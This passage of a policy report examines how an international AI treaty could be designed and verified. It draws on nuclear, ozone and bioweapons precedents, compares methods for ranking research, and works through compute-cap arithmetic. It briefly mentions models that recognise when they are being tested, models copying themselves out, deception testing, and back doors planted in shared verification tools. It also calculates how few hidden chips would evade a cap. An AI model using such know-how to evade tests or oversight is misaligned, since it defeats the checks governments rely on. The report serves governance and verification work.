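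Specialists from both sides' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help with the dispute. The unusual solution, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, was for each country to explode a device at its own test site while the other measured it there. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second followed in Kazakhstan in September. The American aim, according to a 1988 White House statement in the Reagan Library, was to give Moscow the information it needed to accept CORRTEX, the measuring system that Washington preferred. The experiment worked, and the governments agreed on a verification protocol. The treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. Ringdal thinks that even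 the unratified limit had helped to make tests smaller.

A quieter effort was preparing for a full ban. After an experts' meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would lead nowhere, as Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recounts. They wanted a permanent process with a political mandate. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which ran three worldwide trials:

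- In 1984, stations exchanged short summaries of the signals they had detected, mostly over the lines of the World Meteorological Organization.
- In 1991, they also sent full recordings to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia.
- From January 1995, more than 50 countries took part in a trial of a single prototype centre, which published details of 99,212 events by 2000 and then handed over to the treaty's own system.

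Negotiations on the comprehensive ban began in January 1994, under a mandate that required delegates to take the group's work into account (the Acronym Institute has the text). They finished in 1996, which was quick for a treaty that includes a network of 170 seismic stations. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and some, including the United States and China, have not. Twenty years of shared technical work made the text possible, but the US Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999.

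### Ozone: a weak start and quick corrections

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists published measurements of a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

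In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They accepted these cuts before anyone had firmly established the cause of the most alarming observation, the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that same month, and scientists released the results that tied it to CFCs only after the signing. Governments also left the procedure for dealing with countries that broke the rules to later meetings.

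Halving CFCs turned out to be far too little. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. They could start with a target that was too weak because the protocol had a quick procedure for tightening it and because ozone loss builds up gradually.

Ozone was also unusually easy to protect by treaty. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were on the way, and cheating brought no military advantage. Cheating could also be detected, because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 American scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others soon traced much of it to eastern China.

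### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but provides hardly any means of checking compliance. Parties may consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. When the convention entered into force in March 1975, the Soviet Union was already expanding a secret weapons programme under the cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

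The parties tried to add verification afterwards. In September 1991 they set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to study possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group assessed 21 measures, from satellite images to medical examinations of staff. In September 1993 it reported that no single measure was sufficient but that some combinations could be useful. Talks on a binding protocol started in 1995, and the chair presented a complete text in spring 2001. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. The negotiations then collapsed.

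The technical complaint was partly justified, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. But VEREX had no agreed standard for how much detection would be enough, so calling a measure "useful" didn't settle whether it was adequate. The parties had also lost their bargaining power. In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, Washington could withhold ratification until it got the checks it wanted. By 1991 all the important states had already joined the biological convention, so a state that disliked inspectors could refuse them without giving anything up.

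The order may not have been a mistake. Moscow would almost certainly have refused inspections in 1972, so the alternative may have been no convention at all. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 189 parties and no withdrawals, which suggests that the norm has some value even without inspectors.

### Why AI leaves less time

The four agreements postponed different things, and the delays were long.

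| First agreement | What it settled | What states left for later | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | 33 years to a text, which is still not in force |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | 150-kiloton limit | Detailed verification | 16 years |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Research and cooperation | Cuts | Two and a half years to the first cuts, five to a full phase-out |
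| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Complete ban | Verification | Still missing |

Even the ozone timetable may be too slow for AI. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If that rate held for 30 months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the tasks would become about 300 times longer. The rate may not hold, but countries that began with a treaty covering only research would be taking a large gamble on a slowdown.

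Mistakes are also harder to undo. The ozone layer recovers slowly once emissions stop, but the weights of a dangerous model remain.

AI verification is easier to test than the detection of nuclear explosions was. In 1958 the experts had a single explosion to study, and each further data point required another. A trial in which inspectors search for hidden chips would mainly require rent and electricity, though it would cause some embarrassment, and governments could repeat it every month. The seismologists also spent years waiting for communications technology, since they began with telex. Some AI verification needs new hardware too, but a blind search for clusters could start now.

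### Signing before the answers are in

Finke responds to the speed problem by proposing a two-stage agreement with restrictions in force from the first stage. He argues that AI needs these early limits because its progress is fast and exponential, whereas ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. NATO members and China would cap training compute at once. A new organisation would then work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, which nobody can yet specify. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose that notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

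Even under this design, drafters still need to set the cap, choose a way to count FLOP and establish some means of checking before the agreement takes effect. The five-year deadline also lets a government end the restrictions by rejecting every proposal and then refusing an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide instead, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on being included.

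A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient, as Finke acknowledges. If efficiency triples every year, the rate MIRI's draft treaty cites, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 100 hidden H100 chips running at half speed could reach in a day. Restrictions on research might slow this trend, but drafters find those clauses the hardest to define.

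#### Annexes that parties can change quickly

A technical annex is the natural place for a number that will need to change, such as a compute limit, but treaties differ in how they treat governments that object to a change. A two-thirds vote under the Montreal Protocol binds even those that object, while an objection under the Chemical Weapons Convention sends the change to a slower procedure. The 1946 whaling convention exempts any state that objects in time, which is why Norway can hunt whales commercially despite the 1982 moratorium. Such an exemption would be useless for frontier AI, because the state most likely to object to a lower compute limit is one with a lot of compute.

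Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority vote can change the controls only on chemicals that the treaty already lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. With the same rule, parties to an AI agreement could vote to lower a training limit in its annex from 10²⁴ to 10²³, but not to replace it with a limit on the compute a model uses once it is running. Drafters can reduce this problem by listing several kinds of limit at the start and setting some at a level that restricts nobody.

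The parties can also choose what happens when they can't agree. If the cap falls on a fixed schedule unless they vote to stop it, the treaty stays strict during a deadlock, whereas a cap that stays the same until they vote to lower it makes the treaty weaker every month the deadlock lasts.

#### Conditional triggers

A trigger clause specifies in advance what the parties must do if certain evidence appears. Bommasani's group recommends these if-then rules because people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on the response. A government that thinks AI-assisted biological weapons are decades away loses little by promising to act if a controlled trial shows otherwise. The conditional treaty in the previous section works this way, with a pause as the response.

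Deciding whether the condition has been met is difficult. In 1958 and 1959, Western delegates wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. A veto might mean that inspections never happen, but without one the parties must trust the instrument completely. AI adds a problem that seismologists didn't have, because some models can recognise a test. Finke also warns that interested groups could manipulate conditions, for example by causing AI incidents to keep restrictions in place.

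Governments could also use a trigger to start a treaty, signing a text whose limits take effect only when inspectors pass a verification trial that both sides have designed. This would formalise what happened with the 150-kiloton limit by setting the pass mark in advance. Without a deadline, though, a reluctant government could delay the trial indefinitely.

### A rule for sorting the gaps

A gap should block signature only if all three of these statements are true:

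1. A duty that starts on the first day depends on the answer.
2. A wrong guess could leave a party worse off than it would be with no treaty, before the parties could correct it.
3. No stopgap would do in the meantime, such as a cautious number, a cruder inspection method or a narrower scope.

If any of them is false, states can sign before the gap is closed. The agreement should then state who will close it, by what date, and which rule applies if they fail.

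Comparing a treaty with no treaty separates errors in a limit from errors in verification. A compute cap that is too high does little good, but apart from false comfort it leaves nobody worse off than having no cap. A cap that only honest states obey can leave them far behind a state that cheats. By this rule, underground tests didn't have to hold up the 1963 treaty, because governments could leave them out of it, and the Montreal Protocol could start with cuts that were too small. But the rule would have blocked the Biological Weapons Convention, and someone who values the norm that convention created could fairly count that against the rule.

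Applied to the ten gaps, it gives these results:

| Gap | Does it block signature? | Reason, or what to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Least compute for a dangerous ability | No | Start with a cautious number in an annex and review it often |
| How to count repeated training | No, but the text needs a rule | Count all training of one model together until engineers agree on something better |
| Finding hidden clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips | Yes, for a cap near 10²⁴ FLOP | A thousand hidden chips could break the cap in three weeks |
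| Telling what registered chips are doing | No, if states accept crude methods | Station inspectors on site or switch the chips off |
| Where banned research begins | No | Leave the ban to a protocol and lower the cap as efficiency improves |
| Smallest team that could make a large efficiency gain | No | It matters only once there is a research ban |
| What a worrying test score proves | Yes, if a score can force a pause | A wrong reading could halt one country's companies and spare another's |
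| Whether a rival accepts a national institute's result | Yes, for the same treaty | Neither side would pause on a result it rejects |
| How to assign a system to a risk tier | No | Sign the framework convention and leave tiers to the protocol |
| Whose risk estimates count | No, for the convention | Settle it before anyone produces estimates for the protocol |

Some of these answers depend on the compute limit. With 1,000 hidden chips running at half speed, it would take more than six years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with 10,000, which are probably fairly easy to find, it would take nearly eight months. A government that wanted a treaty soon could therefore choose a limit that inspectors can already check. Such a treaty would still allow whatever developers can build below 10²⁶ FLOP, much as the 1963 test ban still allowed underground nuclear tests.

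## Choosing which questions to research first

Three gaps can keep states from signing an agreement: how to find hidden clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips, what a worrying test score proves, and how to get a rival to accept a national institute's result. The other seven will need answers eventually, but few people are qualified to work on any of them, so someone has to decide what to fund first. Researchers have published many agendas to help with that decision, but the agendas set different priorities, largely because their methods give weight to different things.

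The usual starting point is a 2018 agenda in which the political scientist Allan Dafoe sorted the field's questions into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the ideal form of governance. In later agendas, researchers have tried to work out which questions to study first.

### Working back from possible futures

The scenario method starts with stories about how governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher used it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda for MIRI that describes four scenarios, based partly on other people's accounts. For each scenario, they ask what would have to be true for it to work, what the main difficulties are, how to reduce them (if necessary by switching to another scenario), and what a successful end would look like. This produced a list of about 400 research questions.

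| Scenario | What happens | A sample question | Risks that Barnett and Scher rate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI work, then use them | What compute needs monitoring once a halt begins? | None |
| US National Project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | How can anyone measure the American lead? | Loss of control, war, lasting authoritarian rule |
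| Light-Touch | Companies lead and governments intervene little | How much should governments see of private development? | Loss of control, misuse |
| Threat of Sabotage | States slow each other down by threatening rival projects | Which kinds of sabotage would work, and would they escalate? | War |

The method is good at finding questions that people would probably miss when reading a draft treaty. It also shows when an answer would help in one scenario but do harm in another. For example, better security for model weights is useful in the Light-Touch scenario. But the Threat of Sabotage scenario depends on security that keeps out terrorists while still letting rival states see and interfere with each other's progress, so making weights impossible to steal could upset the balance between those states.

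The catalogue's 400 questions are far too many for a planner, and they aren't ranked. Barnett and Scher say that many are "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects" and expect to make progress on only a small subset themselves. The risk ratings are their own judgement, and the two researchers concentrate on the Off Switch because they think a halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Someone who disagrees can still use the catalogue by looking for questions that matter in several scenarios. Two good candidates are how many AI chips exist and whether governments can control AI through them.

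### Scores, and what they reward

To get a ranking, most agenda-setters ask experts for numbers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

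- *Importance:* solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability:* an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings. Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest (21.25), followed by tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (20.22), tests for deception and similar behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13).

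The exact order of the ranking means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. The general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable because it appears throughout the top 15.

The most useful result for treaty planners is probably the list of areas that scored at least 4 for importance but did badly on tractability:

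| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling who and what can access a model | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Securing the supply chain and development process | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
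| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.0 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Training models to supervise stronger ones, step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 |

Confidential computing uses hardware that hides code and data while a program runs, even from the machine's operator. This could be very important for inspections, because a chip's owner wants to prove what the chip did without revealing how. A low tractability score here means that respondents doubted $10 million would achieve much, not that the problem is hopeless. That sum is large for a foundation grant but small for a government one, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend bigger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of security engineering. A finance ministry that copied the ranking would be setting its priorities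 as if it had only $10 million to spend.

A second exercise shows even more clearly how the choice of metric changes the order. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, began with five interviews, from which they drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance, after which seven more rated the effort it would take. Two researchers then counted how many organisations were already working on each one. The final formula is:

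cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. One 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s. Suppose three experts in a panel of ten give a project a 5 and the other seven give it a 4. The project scores 37, enough for eighth place. If one of the three changes their 5 to a 4, the score falls to 28 and the project drops out of the top ten.

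They published both scores for 20 of their 68 projects. These are six of them, with their ranks among the 20:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| US strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 (12th) |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 (4th) | 0.02 (20th) |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
| Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using weights | 35.54 (9th) | 0.03 (joint 17th) |
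| Specifications for elite teams that attack AI systems to test them | 18.00 (16th) | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Online hub of security guidance | 8.75 (20th) | 2.29 (1st) |

The hub moves from last to first because it is cheap and almost nobody else is building one. Confidential computing scores poorly partly because it is hard and partly because of the "+ 1" term, which assumes that everyone working on a problem contributes equally. A project with 19 existing efforts gets a twentieth of the score it would get with none. That may be sensible for a small funder looking for neglected work, but it makes less sense for a treaty, which needs one working method that rivals accept, and nineteen unfinished attempts don't provide that. Auditing protocols score well on both measures, so a planner can back them without deciding which measure is right.

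### Panels that revise and meetings that agree

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. This is meant to let them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most famous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study held between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

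Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Centralised power (3.47) and false information (3.44) were so close behind that the order matters little. The risks differed more in their chance of catastrophe, which was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. People's excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone for their three greatest concerns, but twentieth of the 24 risks by severity.

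This ranking of dangers gives little guidance on what to research, because nobody asked the panel how easy each risk would be to reduce. The experts did rate every risk again, assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. The drop is weak evidence that a treaty would help, because the experts may have imagined quite different precautions, and a risk that starts high has more room to fall.

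The Delphi format can also show where people disagree. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in 2024 without seeking consensus. Of those who answered, 86% thought robust global treaties or governing bodies for AI by 2030 desirable, while 28% thought them likely. A planner could run a similar survey on a draft clause, with experts from the states that would have to sign the agreement. Their written reasons would help show whether they disagree about facts, which research might settle, or about what they want.

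At a consensus meeting, participants negotiate a text instead of filling in scores. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Lan Xue, wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing agendas. They sent it to more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The committee then revised it over several rounds, keeping to points of broad agreement. The final text covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

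A text that a hundred people can accept tends to be broad, and this one doesn't identify which topic to fund first. It also leaves out policy research. Its glossary defines "verification" as showing that an AI system meets its specification, which is different from checking whether a state complies with a treaty.

The paper is valuable mainly because researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to it alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took part as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit any government to anything, but a negotiator who proposes one of its research topics can at least show that scientists on both sides consider it worthwhile.

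The organisers repeated the exercise in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because a rising number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also sorts the most urgent topics by policy area, which makes it easier to use. Two of these topics bear on how to interpret a worrying test score: studies that measure how much a model really helps a would-be attacker, and evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

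### What one answer is worth

None of these methods asks whether anyone would act on the answer. O'Brien's respondents rated importance on the assumption that somebody would put the solutions into practice, and Gekker's formula has no term for it either. For a treaty, that is often the main uncertainty. Decision analysts deal with it by estimating the value of information, which in a simple form is:

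value of an answer = (chance that it changes a clause × gain if it does) − cost of the research

Suppose drafters plan to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP because nobody knows whether inspectors can find small clusters of hidden chips. They would lower the cap to 10²⁴ FLOP if inspectors in a blind trial found nine out of ten clusters of 1,000 chips within two weeks. The figures in this example are invented, but a planner could replace each with a real estimate.

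The inspectors have a 25% chance of passing. If they do, a government that wants the lower cap would be willing to pay $2 billion for it. The United States could run the trial alone for $20 million. American officials would then have an 80% chance of accepting a good result and Chinese officials a 20% chance, so the chance that both accept it is 16% if their decisions are independent. Multiplying by the 25% chance of a pass gives a 4% chance that the clause changes. The expected gain is $80 million, or $60 million after the trial's cost.

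If the two countries designed and ran the trial together, it might cost twice as much but give each side an 80% chance of accepting the result. The chance that both accept would rise to 64%, and the chance of a new clause to 16%. The trial would then be worth $280 million, which makes paying for a rival's participation by far the best use of the second $20 million.

The test of whether American and Chinese reviewers agree on what a research ban covers is a much smaller project and a useful comparison. Suppose it costs $500,000 and has a 20% chance of changing a clause, and that the change would be worth $200 million.

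| | American trial | Joint trial | Reviewers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the clause changes | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| Gain if it does | $2 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Cost | $20 million | $40 million | $0.5 million |
| Value of the answer | $60 million | $280 million | $39.5 million |
| Value per dollar spent | $3 | $7 | $79 |

The reviewers' test provides much more value per dollar, but the joint trial is worth seven times as much in total. The choice between the security hub and confidential computing involves the same conflict. A planner who can afford both the test and the trial should do both. A planner with exactly $40 million should run the trial, because paying for the test would leave most of the money unspent but not enough to run the trial.

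The $2 billion is the least reliable number here, but it often doesn't matter much. The joint trial pays for itself as long as the chance of changing the clause is above 2%, and when two projects concern the same clause, the gain is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which ranks higher. The chance of a change deserves more care, because it may be close to zero if the drafters have already settled the cap, however good the research is.

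A failed search can be just as valuable as a successful one. If the drafters were about to adopt 10²⁴ without any trial, it would keep them from setting a cap that only honest states obey. The formula leaves out the risk that a cheating state could use published detection rates to choose a cluster size that inspectors are unlikely to find. The parties may therefore want to keep some of the results confidential.

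### Topics that rivals can study together

Joint research raises the chance that both sides accept the answer, but it can also help a rival build better AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest checking a proposed topic for four dangers:

- The work could advance the most capable AI worldwide, including its harmful abilities.
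- The rival could gain more from it than the other partner does.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- A partner could use its access to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software.

They apply these tests to four areas of research. They judge the first two in the table less difficult than the others but don't rule out any of the four.

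| Area | Main worries | A safer way to do it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Engineers learn about a rival's chips and security systems, or plant a back door that lets them fake compliance | Check only agreed claims, and develop the tools in the open with rewards for finding flaws | Easier |
| Protocols and best practices | States push standards that favour their own companies | Write down what everyone already knows, and avoid national-security details | Easier |
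| Shared infrastructure | A partner misuses shared computing power or tampers with the system | Share general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect | Harder |
| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve the model, and some tests reveal secrets about weapons or hacking | Study the reliability of tests in general, or test for harmless subjects such as biased content | Harder |

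Verification is a good candidate for early research because it mostly confirms claims that somebody has already made. A method for proving how much compute a training run used, for example, doesn't make the next model any better. Research on evaluations can improve models, because testers look for ways to get a model's best performance. One such method, telling the model to "think step by step", markedly improved performance on many tasks.

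Older cases suggest how partners can limit what they reveal. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knows in advance what the cameras can record. The Joint Verification Experiment allowed much closer access, but only for measurements the two sides had agreed on.

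Of the gaps that block signature, the hidden-chip search fits these criteria best. Its organisers should limit inspectors to the powers in the draft treaty, because neither government will want to show how its spies would look for a cluster. Work on test scores is more delicate, so rivals could begin with a harmless skill, such as repairing a piece of laboratory equipment, and see whether a model's score predicts how much it helps novices in a controlled trial. They would share the method, and each country could apply it to dangerous skills at home. Each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's secret results, so this only partly closes the gap in acceptance.

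Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation and leave others to assess the benefits, so a topic can pass all four of their tests and still not be worth studying. A planner should therefore estimate the value of the answer first, then use the tests to decide how to do the work and with whom.

### How agendas go wrong

Most respondents to these surveys live in Europe or North America. In the June 2026 Delphi study, they made up 79% of the experts who gave a region, while 17 experts came from Asia and two from Africa. If all 17 Asian experts and nobody else had named the same risk as a top concern, it would have scored well under 10%, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks. A unanimous view from the region that includes China would therefore have ranked low. The security agenda has a similar slant. Its most important project is a strategy for the American government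 to deter other nations from stealing or sabotaging AI. That is a reasonable goal for the United States, but a joint programme with China is unlikely to adopt it.

It would be better for each side to rank the questions separately and then compare the lists. Inviting a few more Chinese experts would help less, because an average would still hide their views. A question near the top of both lists is an obvious place to start. A question that matters to only one side may still be worth researching if that side won't sign an agreement without an answer.

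Money can affect a research agenda even when no funder dictates the results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues report that it had no influence on the data or the analysis. The security agenda raises more concern because three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the method. Auditing protocols and specifications for elite testing teams ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose these ties at the start, and RAND, a research institute that co-led the study, had independent reviewers look specifically for bias. The rankings may well be right, but a government should want to see those two items also rank highly in an exercise run by people who don't sell them.

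Expert scoring has a built-in conflict of interest. O'Brien's team recruited mainly researchers who had published in each area, and asked them to rate only areas they knew. So the respondents judging whether $10 million would bring progress in a field were often people who might receive the money. Respondents were anonymous, so nobody can check how much this affected the scores. Asking people from neighbouring fields to score the same areas would give some idea.

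For a treaty, the most serious omission is that hardly anyone who would use the answers takes part. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves in O'Brien's survey, only one worked mainly for a government. The share was about 5% in the Delphi study and higher at the security workshop, at four of 14. The first Singapore meeting included staff from several national AI safety institutes but nobody from an American federal agency. Even participants who work for a government may not be negotiators, and an official who tests models may not know which clauses the foreign ministry is struggling to agree on.

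In the 1990s, delegates to the nuclear test-ban talks had a mandate to take seismologists' work into account. AI has no such talks yet, so planners need another way to find out which facts negotiators will need. They could ask treaty lawyers and former arms-control negotiators to play the two delegations in a mock negotiation over a draft agreement, and record each point at which one side refuses to continue without a particular fact. Each question on the resulting list would be tied to a clause, a person who wants the answer and a deadline. A proposed project with none of these may still be good science, but it should compete for a different budget.

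## Research needed to define what is restricted

Delegations in a mock negotiation would probably get stuck early on choosing a numerical threshold, because developers have to know where the restriction starts. Drafters can base the threshold on compute, measured ability or a combination of the two, and different facts are missing for each option.

### Counting the compute

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

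training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that maximum the run actually achieves. Suppose someone has 16 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and keeps them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and a hundred times as long, about five years, to reach 10²⁴. (The earlier table of hidden clusters gives four years because it assumes 50% utilisation.)

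*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that drafters can state a compute limit as total compute, in FLOP, or as processing speed, in FLOP per second. A limit on total compute applies to a model, so somebody has to add up all the computation that went into it. A speed limit applies to a site, and inspectors can largely work out the site's speed from its chip count. But an owner with enough time can reach any total on slow equipment, so drafters who choose a speed limit have to decide how many months or years of hidden training to guard against.

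An agreement that limits compute has to specify which chips count and the numerical precision at which their speed is measured. MIRI considers most ordinary processors too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects states to widen the definition of AI compute as algorithms improve. Researchers disagree about which work to include. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some would count only the initial training, while others would also count later improvements to the model and the compute used to run it.

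### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every *d* years as training methods improve. An ability that takes compute C today will take C ÷ 2^(t/d) after *t* years. A fixed compute limit will therefore, after *t* years, allow abilities that today take up to 2^(t/d) times the limit.

The best-known estimate of *d* comes from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. (The threefold yearly saving that MIRI's draft treaty cites works out at 7.6 months.) The range looks tolerable until it goes into the exponent:

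| Years without a change to the limit | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 28 times |
| 3 | 5.9 times | 23 times | 147 times |
| 5 | 20 times | 181 times | 4,096 times |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP left unchanged for five years would, by the end, allow capabilities that required between 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at signing. That range is too wide for drafters to choose a sensible five-year limit.

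The true uncertainty is probably larger. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, an ability no treaty would restrict. The compute needed for hacking or laboratory work may fall faster or slower. Their data also stop before developers began to rely heavily on newer training methods. *d* may also be shrinking, because AI now does part of the research that improves algorithms. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR assessment suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that cut *d* from eight months to four, the factor after three years would be 512 instead of 23.

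METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to assess AI R&D acceleration. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and a foreign government would have seen even less.

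Better algorithms also make old, hidden chips more useful. With today's methods, the 16 chips above need five years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If *d* is eight months, the owner could wait 19 months for better methods, train for a little under a year, and have an equally capable model in about two and a half years. Across the range for *d*, the total time is 22 to 42 months. This assumes the owner learns of the new methods, which a ban on research is supposed to make harder.

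If the parties lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve, a violation takes fewer and fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". Suppose a treaty starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and a cheat is prepared to train for a year. Reaching the limit at 40% utilisation would take about 8,000 chips, which inspectors could probably find. If *d* is eight months, the parties must lower the limit to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, and the cheat then needs only 350 chips. After five years, the cheat needs only 44.

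A compute limit therefore works only for a limited time, which drafters can estimate before signing. If searches become unreliable at around 1,000 chips, this limit is three halvings from that point, or about two years. Across the range for *d*, the estimate runs from 15 months to three and a half years.

### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

The case for compute limits is based on the fact that more compute produced more capable models when developers spent nearly all their compute on one long training run. Three developments have since weakened this relationship.

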